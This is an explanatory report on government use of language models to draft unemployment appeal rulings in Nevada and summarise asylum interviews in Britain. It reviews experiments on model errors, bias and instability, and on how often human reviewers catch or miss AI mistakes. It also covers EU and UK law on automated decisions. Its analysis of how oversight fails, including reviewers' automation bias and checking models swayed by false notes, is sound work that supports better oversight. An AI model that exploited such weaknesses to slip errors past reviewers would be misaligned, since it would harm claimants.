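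The model is used only after a hearing ends, so it can shorten the wait for hearings only if referees use the hours they save to hold more hearings. During the launch of DETR's new online claims system, the Las Vegas television station KTNV reported on Amanda Hair, whom the agency had approved and then denied, and who had been waiting months for a hearing.

In 2023, with 40,000 appeals outstanding, there was a strong case for giving up some accuracy to decide appeals faster. By 2026 the backlog had shrunk and DETR had much more time to be careful. Stanfield's remaining argument is that the state does not want to be "caught flat footed again" in the next crisis. A system already proven in quiet times would be valuable then, but referees would also be under the most pressure to sign drafts quickly. Michele Evermore, a former Labor Department official, raised that worry about the original backlog.

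### Consent, notice and the Legislature

The model can process claimants' appeals without their consent, and Driscoll wrote that they cannot opt out. He also found it unclear whether anyone would tell them about the model. State Senator Dina Neal objected that the state was contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge". DETR responds that the data stays in the continental United States, that the state controls the encryption keys, and that Google may not use the information for anything else.

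Those protections concern privacy and don't help a claimant who thinks the ruling is wrong. Consent might not help much either, since people who refused could end up in a slower queue. Notice that a model drafted the ruling would be easy to give and more useful. Nevada claimants have one advantage over asylum seekers in Britain, because the text the model drafts becomes the ruling they receive. The housekeeper could see that hers never mentions the text messages. If she also knew that a model had drafted it from the file, she could tell the review board that the software had probably missed an exhibit, and ask for the draft.

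Notice also has to reach people. In 2023 DETR told Letitia L'Heureux, a small-business owner, that it would hear her two appeals together. She won and thought the matter was over. But DETR still wanted $5,600 on the second claim, and it had posted the demand to her online account without sending an email or a letter. She found it only when a reporter's call prompted her to check the account.

State Senator Skip Daly has been the most persistent critic. After a 2024 presentation on legislatures' use of AI, he asked, "Are we out of our ever-loving minds?" He expects reliance on the tool to grow: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The union that represents state workers opposes using AI in place of their judgement. Neal's bill to increase state oversight of AI failed in 2025, but on 27 August 2026 an interim committee agreed to put forward a new bill on transparency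 and bias in automated decisions, according to News From The States. The Legislature will take it up in the session that starts on 1 February 2027.

Senator Edgar Flores, who chairs the committee, wants to ensure "that there is a human that ultimately is making these decisions". DETR could reply that it already meets this standard because a referee signs every ruling. A law with that wording would change little in Nevada unless it also said what the referee must read or decide before seeing the draft.

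## Experiments on model errors and on the people who check them

A referee's signature protects a claimant if the draft was right, or if it was wrong and the referee noticed. Nevada has not published how often its drafts are right or how often referees notice the wrong ones. Researchers have measured both rates in controlled experiments, where they fix the right answer in advance or change one detail of a case at a time. Current models do very well on some kinds of case and badly on others. The people who check them miss a large share of the mistakes and reject some correct answers.

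### Complete files and clear rules

The best result for models comes from an experiment about an invented car accident. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, two law professors, had 61 US federal judges read papers about a passenger badly injured while a friend was driving. Her damages for pain and similar harm were $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions the judge sat in Wyoming, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it was South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both friends lived.

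The judges gave the expected answer 52% of the time. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on the same case papers, running each of the eight versions of the case 25 times, and the model gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well. Among older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90% and GPT-4.1 in 50%. Although GPT-4.1 came out almost a year after GPT-4o, it got every Wyoming version wrong, apparently because it favoured the state where the friends lived whatever the rule. An agency that switches to a later model therefore has to test again.

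The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also doubt that all the judges' departures were mistakes, because the South Dakota test leaves room for judgement. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%, so some may have wanted the injured woman to be paid in full. A model that always applies rules strictly is better for a claimant who plainly meets the conditions than for one who needs an official to use discretion.

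*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a test of several models on the English language requirement for British citizenship. All the frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, were right every time, while GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 48.8%. Agencies don't always use the best model available. In 2026 the Home Office used GPT-4o to process asylum interviews, when the model was two years old.

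Officials often make mistakes in some of this work. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect and that the federal workers' compensation system gets 20% to 40% of its cases wrong. A current model would probably make fewer errors when given a complete file and a clear rule.

### When a fact is missing

Most benefit files are incomplete. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department, which let them use the guidance it gives to new unemployment adjudicators. They wrote three kinds of cases: clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, and impossible to decide without another fact. They gave the cases to four leading AI platforms, along with the relevant statutes, regulations and guidance.

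In one case an employer had dismissed a worker for using drugs at work, and Colorado law set five requirements for refusing benefits on that ground. With all five facts in the file, the models decided correctly. When the researchers removed one, the models still gave a firm answer. Across all the cases that lacked the facts needed for a decision, they were right only 15% of the time on average. Random guessing among "eligible", "ineligible" and "not enough information" would have been right a third of the time.

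Telling the models to withhold a decision when information was missing made them withhold decisions in clear cases too. Splitting the task into steps worked. The software first lists what the law requires, then checks each requirement against the facts in the file. If nothing is missing, it gives a decision. Otherwise, it lists the missing information. This method was right in 89% of all cases.

The tested platforms drew on retrieved legal texts, as Nevada's tool does. But Nevada's drafts cannot propose asking for more evidence, such as the employer's attendance record, though a good adjudicator would often do so. An early yes or no decides a case despite a missing fact, much as Michigan's default rule decided cases despite a missing reply.

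Models also differ in how well they find a fact that is in the file. For *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a Canadian team had Qwen3.5, a small model that anyone can download, read refugee decisions to identify claimants who had applied late. Of 46 late claims identified by a stronger model, Qwen3.5 found 37 and marked most of the others as unclear, which is a useful kind of failure because a person can then check those claims.

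Models had more trouble with relevance than with dates. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes another Canadian team's work with a large child welfare agency, whose files hold a plan for each family and the caseworkers' daily notes. The models could trace themes through a case, but they could not correctly pick out which notes bore on the family's goals, especially in complicated cases. Summarizing an asylum interview also requires judging which details are relevant.

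### Close cases

When a case has no clearly right answer, the worry is that two people with the same case get different results. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model condense each appeal into five paragraphs with changed names, then put every question to three models 20 times each. They set the models' randomness control to zero, so the same text should have produced the same answer.

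Over 20 runs per question, Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These figures count a question as unstable even if only one answer in 20 differed. Two runs of such a question, picked at random, would differ only one time in ten, so the chance that GPT-4o would flip a given person's result is much lower than 43%. The models' makers have since replaced all three. The only later model Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested was OpenAI's o1, which was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. GPT-5 gave the same verdict in all 25 runs of each version of the car accident case, which suggests that newer models are steadier, though that case was easier.

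A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found none of the analysis unsound. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. This complicates human review because an official sees only one draft. If that draft denies the claim with good reasoning, nothing in it would lead the official to suspect that another run might have granted the claim with equally good reasoning.

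The wording of a prompt can also change a model's decisions. In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) had GPT-4o decide an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. Another research team had already given versions of the case to 31 federal judges and 91 law students. Like the students, GPT-4o mostly followed precedent and ignored how likeable the defendant was, while the judges were swayed by it. But GPT-4o seemed to lean towards upholding the conviction, even when precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran then asked it to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had been correct. It disagreed with the trial court much more often when precedent supported doing so, but its answers also began to depend on how likeable the defendant was, which should not have counted. When asked to predict how 25 judges would vote, it gave nearly the same vote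 count for every version of the case.

That tendency matters for a tool like Nevada's, which works on appeals against the agency's own decisions. A prompt that asks whether to affirm or reverse a denial may produce more affirmances than one that asks whether the claimant qualifies, and nobody outside DETR knows which prompt Nevada's tool uses.

*Judge AI* also contains an accidental test of summaries. The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o, so the researchers gave it summaries. They later reran the experiment on other models, some of which could take the full text. The defendant's character affected the decisions in none of the seven sets of runs that used summaries, but in four of the eight that used the full text. The models differed too, so the summaries may not be the whole cause. Posner and Saran think summarising probably removed the subtle details about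 the defendant. Those details were legally irrelevant, but in an asylum interview such details may decide the claim.

### What past cases do to the next one

Nevada's software also gives its model passages from earlier appeals. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) tested how such past cases affect current models' decisions. They paraphrased nine public policies, mostly on refunds and warranties but including the US tax agency's rules on waiving penalties, and wrote 65 borderline requests. They then showed a model each request with three near-copies, changing either the copies' recorded decisions or their facts.

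In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model tested, approved the refund in three of six runs when shown no past cases. It approved none of six when also shown three weaker complaints marked "deny", and all six when the researchers relabelled those complaints "approve". Across all requests, changing only the labels raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria cut the effect to 22 points.

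Smaller Claude and GPT models also followed the labels, by 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 23 for GPT-6 Luna. The largest ones tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not. But when Yao and colleagues removed the labels, the facts of the past cases still shifted the decisions of all six Claude and GPT models, in the opposite direction. A request shown beside strong cases looked weak by comparison. Ten minutes of hot water became a "minor inconvenience" next to guests who had no running water at all. The gap in approvals between strong and weak neighbours was 13 to 41 points.

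The setting favours large effects because the researchers chose requests that DeepSeek had already decided both ways and placed near-copies beside them. But wrong labels still shifted DeepSeek's decisions by about 16 points when a keyword search picked the past cases from a store with no near-copies of the request. An unemployment agency that uses a cheaper model with a store of old rulings could therefore repeat its referees' mistakes. Those mistakes matter less with a better model, but a worker with an ordinary grievance may still lose because the search retrieved three very serious ones.

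### Which way the errors lean, and for whom

Few of these studies report wrongful denials and wrongful grants separately, though that distinction is most of what matters to the people concerned. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) touches on it by comparing models with human experts who assess people with these disorders for disability benefits. The experts granted the benefit slightly more often than the models did, but the difference was only just statistically significant, and it doesn't show which of them was right.

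There is more evidence about nationality, but most of it concerns old models. *Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose one immigrant from each of 10,000 invented pairs, copying an earlier survey of people. Both models showed preferences by country of origin and, like people, gave most weight to whether the applicant had work lined up. An earlier unauthorised entry made people 29% less likely to choose an applicant, other things being equal, but GPT-4 rejected almost all such applicants. Many refugees have no authorised way in, so a model that did this would be a poor choice for asylum work. However, a forced choice between two people exaggerates such preferences, and Mao and Zhao did not test later models.

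The direction of bias also varies across tasks. Mao and Zhao found that the models favoured privileged groups, but in *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o disfavoured traditionally privileged groups when making decisions and showed little bias when only summarising. This is mildly reassuring for the Home Office's tool, which summarises and does not recommend. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) reports that nationality bias was lower in English than in other languages, and that step-by-step reasoning in those other languages often made it worse.

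The best-known experiment on dialect is by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave models statements by imaginary defendants and changed only whether the text was in African American English or standard English. The models convicted about 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. All the models they tested are now old.

A reviewer would struggle to spot such a bias from the reasons a model gives. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model rejected a loan application full of grammatical errors and approved one with the same finances in flawless English. The rejection cited the credit score, which was 584 in both. Anyone who read only the rejection would have thought it sensible, because the bias shows up only when somebody also runs the second version.

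### How much error a review leaves

A simple formula gives the share of decisions that are still wrong after a person has checked a model's drafts. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *w* the share of right drafts that reviewers spoil. The error left is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The wrong decisions that remain after review include the errors reviewers miss and the errors they add. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, the most that Nevada's contract allows, and reviewers catch half of those errors but make 2% of the correct drafts wrong. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, and reviewers miss 50 of them. They also introduce errors into 18 of the 900 correct drafts, so 68 decisions, or 6.8%, are wrong.

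Suppose a fraction *e* of drafts are wrong, and reviewers correct a share *c* of those but introduce errors into a share *w* of the correct ones. Review then improves on the drafts only if *c* is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times *w*, a ratio that rises as the drafts get more accurate. At a 10% error rate, *c* must be more than nine times *w*, which is quite likely. At a 2% error rate, it must be more than 49 times *w*, so reviewers who introduce errors into 2% of the correct drafts would have to correct 98% of the wrong ones just to break even.

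The total can also hide an imbalance between kinds of error. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong drafts are wrongful denials and 40 are wrongful grants, and that reviewers who fear an audit catch 32 of the wrongful grants but only 18 of the wrongful denials. They still catch half of the errors, but 42 of the 50 they miss are wrongful denials. Agencies would need to measure *c* separately for each kind of error and for each group of claimants.

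Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people decided whether to renew a teacher's contract after seeing a prediction of how well the teacher would do. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow predictions of poor performance when these matched stereotypes about the teacher's ethnic group. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful, in which case the effect may fade.

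### Caseworkers and doctors with advice of known quality

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work of a benefits office. In it, 125 caseworkers from charities in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps, each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Two experts had confirmed the right answers. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, presented as a chatbot's but written in advance so that the researchers could fix how many were right, from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

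| Suggestions the caseworkers saw | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% right | 57% |
| 80–93% right | 73% |
| 96–100% right | 76% |

Advice helped at every level, and good advice helped a lot. But caseworkers with nearly perfect suggestions still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so they must have rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the right suggestions, which makes *w* over 20%, not 2%. On the hardest questions, caseworkers with perfect suggestions scored 65%, though they would have scored 100% if they had accepted every suggestion.

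The same caseworkers followed wrong advice on questions they could have answered themselves. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Even if caseworkers working alone had got every easy question right, at most a third resisted the error, so *c* was no higher than 33% on the questions where it should have been highest. Gosciak and colleagues think caseworkers could not always tell good suggestions from bad.

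These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims, and they had to answer without a manual or a search engine. An official who signs a finished draft can accept it by doing nothing, so *w* would probably be much lower in an agency, and *c* would tend to be lower too.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions both unaided and with a model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the advice. Physicians who had been right alone kept their answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong, and those who had been wrong switched to the model's correct answer 64% of the time.

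These figures give rough estimates of *c* and *w*, assuming the questions the model got wrong were no harder for physicians than the rest. On the questions the model got wrong, physicians would have answered 71% correctly on their own and kept 65% of those answers, so *c* is about 46%. On the questions it got right, they would have answered 29% incorrectly on their own and kept 36% of those answers, so *w* is about 10%.

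| | Drafts wrong (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Right drafts spoiled (*w*) | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Same reviewers, better drafts | 2% | 50% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Errors caught as by caseworkers on easy questions, at best | 10% | 33% | 2% | 8.5% |
| Reviewers like the physicians | 10% | 46% | 10% | 14.4% |

In the second and fourth rows, the agency would have made fewer mistakes by signing every draft unread, so an agency can't assume that review improves decisions. These results don't justify skipping review, because a person can ask for a missing document, hear a witness or notice that the law has changed, and none of these experiments tested that.

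In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He thought such policies also do harm, because they make a faulty tool look safe and shift the blame from the agency that bought it to the clerk who signed off. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

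Reviewers' own accounts may leave out what influenced their decisions. In the war crimes appeal, the judges' votes depended on how sympathetic the defendant was, but none of them mentioned this in their written reasons. For the same reason, the Home Office's finding that 11 caseworkers felt uninfluenced by the summaries is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence.

### Review designs that researchers have tested

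Having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this step reduced over-reliance. This makes sense because a person who has already written "she was fired" has to notice that the draft has "she quit". The step doesn't eliminate over-reliance, though. The physicians had their own answers to compare with the advice, and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong. It also takes time, because the reviewer has to read the file first, which is most of the work on a 50-page transcript.

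When physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's advice, they accepted right advice more often than when they did not (77% of the time against 34%), but they also resisted wrong advice much less often (35% against 92%). The physicians' own ratings of the sources defined the two groups, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a citation evidently reassures people whether or not the advice is right. One possible explanation is the finding in *Trusting the Tool* that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

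A link from a sentence in an asylum summary to its source, such as line 14 of page 31, meets that condition, and Home Office caseworkers had asked for such references. The links would help them catch an invented detail, such as a second arrest, but not an omission, because omitted information has no sentence to link from.

Highlighting the original text may save readers more time than summarising it. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with an AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time they took by about 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries made no real difference. The students read complaints from private lawsuits, not asylum interviews, but the result supports the asylum legal opinion's suggestion that software should label the transcript and leave the reading to the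 caseworker.

Naming what is missing, as Afane and colleagues' method does, also gives the reviewer something specific to check. If the output reads "The file does not show whether she objected to the pay cut," an official can find out with a phone call. A confident denial gives the official nothing specific to follow up. But Afane and colleagues tested the software, not the officials, so the gain in *c* is still a guess.

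The evidence for planting errors comes from experiments on visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for target objects in cluttered images, rather like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The group later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Airports use a related method, adding pictures of fake weapons to screeners' X-rays. If reading drafts is anything like this, *c* will fall as models improve, because reviewers will go for days without seeing an error. Planting drafts with known mistakes would counter that and let the agency measure *c*. No experiment on benefit or asylum drafts seems to have tried it.

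A second model is a cheap check and is not subject to boredom, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, the three models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, but with the courts on only 46% to 54%. Running the same model again is an even weaker check. Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict in all 20 runs on 89% of the questions, so repeated runs would have flagged only about a tenth of them, though it disagreed with the court nearly half the time.

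A second model can also defer to the first. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false note from an earlier screening could change a checking model's verdict, even when that model could look at the evidence itself. Blocking the influence of such notes also removed some helpful corrections. An agency could avoid part of the problem by hiding the first model's verdict from the second and sending the cases where their verdicts differ to a person.

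### Offices with quotas

Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying them, usually for about an hour, and that nobody will lose a home if they are wrong. It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, paid by the task, on subjects they knew nothing about. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own jobs. Officials who know their field may therefore do better than these experiments imply.

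Paid online workers who hurry through tasks resemble caseworkers with a daily target. Over a third of the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results, partly because divided attention is closer to real working conditions. The caseworkers who failed the check were not significantly less accurate than the others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected a wrong AI suggestion less often when doing so took extra work. An experiment in which agreeing and disagreeing each take one click would therefore overstate how many errors a Nevada referee corrects, since changing a draft there takes more work than signing it.

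People's behaviour changes over time in ways a single session cannot capture. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that when Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail decisions, judges adjusted to its recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week trial of a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. People might equally come to trust a tool more after months without a noticeable mistake.

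Field trials can follow people for longer, but they have seldom measured whether the decisions were right. In the largest, in Pakistan, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first got an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second got access to AI but only general training, and the third got the general training without AI. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and answered questions with citations to a database of rulings and statutes. Judges in the first group were more likely to take up the tool, and The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reported that the trained judges resolved more cases.

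That is valuable in a country with 2.26 million pending cases. But unlike Gosciak and colleagues, the researchers could not fix in advance which of the assistant's answers were wrong, so the trial cannot show how many errors the judges caught. Nobody has yet given officials drafts with known mistakes while they worked under their ordinary targets. That experiment would provide a *c* for an office like the Home Office's.

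## What the law requires in Europe, the United States and Canada

Legislators wrote most rules on automated decisions with software like Michigan's MiDAS in mind, which could find a person guilty of fraud before anyone at the agency had looked at the case. Agencies mostly use language models for more limited tasks. The Home Office's tool summarises interviews and Nevada's drafts rulings, and an official signs the result. Whether the person concerned gets any special protection depends on how the law treats a tool that only sorts, summarises or drafts, and the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada treat such tools quite differently.

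### A credit score that was already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that have the person's explicit consent, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public agency would nearly always need the last exception. Germany's administrative procedure act, for example, allows a fully automated decision if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion.

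A decision can still be "solely" automated if an official merely clicks "confirm", according to 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities. The guidance requires review by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome, and the review must be more than a "token gesture". In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it did not show what those staff were qualified to judge, and the court thought their role was little more than symbolic.

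The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further later that year. A lender had turned down a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after getting a poor credit score for her from the company SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data behind the score and delete any errors. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

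The CJEU rejected that defence in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has serious enough effects. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision, even though another company formally refuses the loan.

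The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. An agency that buys a model from a supplier can create the same problem. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who never invoke it, including those who don't answer letters.

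But the ruling depends heavily on the finding about the banks' behaviour, as a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. In the earlier example of an invented agency with 100,000 claims, the tool flags 6,800 people, 4,900 of them wrongly. If officials refuse every flagged claim, the flag is the decision. If they instead read the files, refuse all 1,900 ineligible people and spot half of the wrong flags, they refuse 4,350 of the 6,800, or 64%, which is well below "almost all". The office still wrongly refuses 2,450 people, and Article 22 would probably protect none of them.

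Nevada's drafts are more like SCHUFA's scores because each one proposes an outcome. If a European referee signed 98% of such drafts, a claimant could argue that the draft was the decision. The agency could reply that the drafts were good and the referee had read them all, and the signing rate wouldn't show who was right. A summary of an asylum interview is hard to describe as a decision, however much the caseworker relies on it, because it proposes no outcome.

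### Explanations, and the right to see what the model wrote

People subject to a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains what that means. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help.

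That last suggestion works well with language models because an agency can run a person's file again with one fact changed. It could then tell a man that the model would have found him eligible if his monthly income had been $650 instead of $300. The agency would have to run each version several times, since the model's answers can vary.

If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

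People whose cases an official decides have a weaker right to ask for their personal data. The CJEU set out its limits in 2014, in a case about applicants for Dutch residence permits who wanted the "minute", an internal note in which one official explains a draft decision to the colleague who will approve it. The court held that they could have the personal data in the note but not the legal analysis, and had no right to a copy of the note if they got those data in another intelligible form. On that reasoning, an applicant could obtain most of a model's summary of her interview, since it consists of facts about her, but perhaps not its recommendation to refuse. The 2014 ruling applied the law before the GDPR, and in 2017 the CJEU read "personal data" more broadly, to include an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers.

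### The AI Act and its exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies more directly to tools that assist a human decision-maker, because its coverage depends mainly on what a tool is for rather than who makes the final decision. Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses, including evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits and whether to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The list also covers hiring, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of staff, so a tool that judged federal employees by five bullet points would fall under it in Europe. It also includes tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and tools that help judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. A humanities grant is probably not an essential benefit, so the use of ChatGPT to sort grants in 2025 might not have been covered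 by the list.

A tool stays on the list even if an official is involved in the process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool that poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists the conditions as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, and performing a preparatory task. The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, meaning it evaluates things about them such as their reliability or finances.

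These conditions separate the tools in the earlier cases fairly well. Software that reads the date and amount on a payslip performs a narrow procedural task. A model that scores claimants for fraud is profiling them, so it is always high-risk. Summaries are harder to classify. The Act's preamble lists indexing, searching and processing text as examples of preparatory work, which favours exempting them, but the Commission wants the exemption read narrowly. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the exemption does not cover a tool that is part of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. An asylum office could therefore hardly claim the exemption for a summary that feeds into a drafted refusal letter.

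Bhavya Johari, who teaches law at Jindal Global University in India, stresses the point in the legal opinion on the British asylum tools that the summariser writes new text for the caseworker instead of indexing existing text. If regulators accept that distinction, software that highlights passages in a transcript has a much stronger claim to the exemption than software that rewrites them. Agencies would then have a legal reason to prefer highlighting, in addition to the practical reason from the experiment with law students.

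An official who pastes case files into an ordinary chatbot is still subject to the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a general-purpose product as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. An agency that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can also take on the maker's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the CJEU would have final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

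The maker of a high-risk tool must design it so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override it. An agency must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. The agency must also tell people when the tool makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Because this duty covers tools that only help to make decisions, it extends to people whom Article 22 leaves out, including those whose cases an official read carefully. Someone who thinks a decision harmed their rights can ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

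Asylum seekers have weaker protection because agencies register their asylum tools in a non-public part of the EU database. Johari also criticises an exception that lets countries drop a two-person check in asylum work. That check applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces, so it would not have protected anyone against a bad summary.

### What applies now, and what starts in December 2027

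Very little of this is in effect yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties on benefits, employment, asylum and justice from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official reason, according to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is that the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. Digital Policy Alert recorded that the deal also set a start date for the right to notice. The right to an explanation is in a later chapter of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably can't use it before December 2027 either.

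Agencies have longer to bring the tools they already use into compliance. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that launches a tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without telling claimants. That gives agencies a reason to launch early, when they know least about how often the tool is wrong.

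Johari argues that international law still limits what asylum offices can do in the meantime. It forbids sending people back to persecution, and a decision-maker cannot respect that ban without an accurate record of what the claimant said. This is a good argument for a lawyer to make on appeal, if the lawyer knows about the summary.

Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments seem to have agreed. In the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), their negotiators reported a compromise that kept the prohibition. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) still made one concession to business by letting a company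 treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Benefits and asylum offices don't usually decide under contracts, so this would make little difference to them.

For now the 2018 wording still applies. EU governments settled their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November a coalition of campaigners, unions and academics was still urging legislators to reject the weaker protections (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

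### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and Parliament then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Agencies and companies may make most such decisions as long as they tell the person, let them give their side, and provide a human reviewer and a way to contest the result. Solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as religion, health or political opinion, still need either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in a contract or the law.

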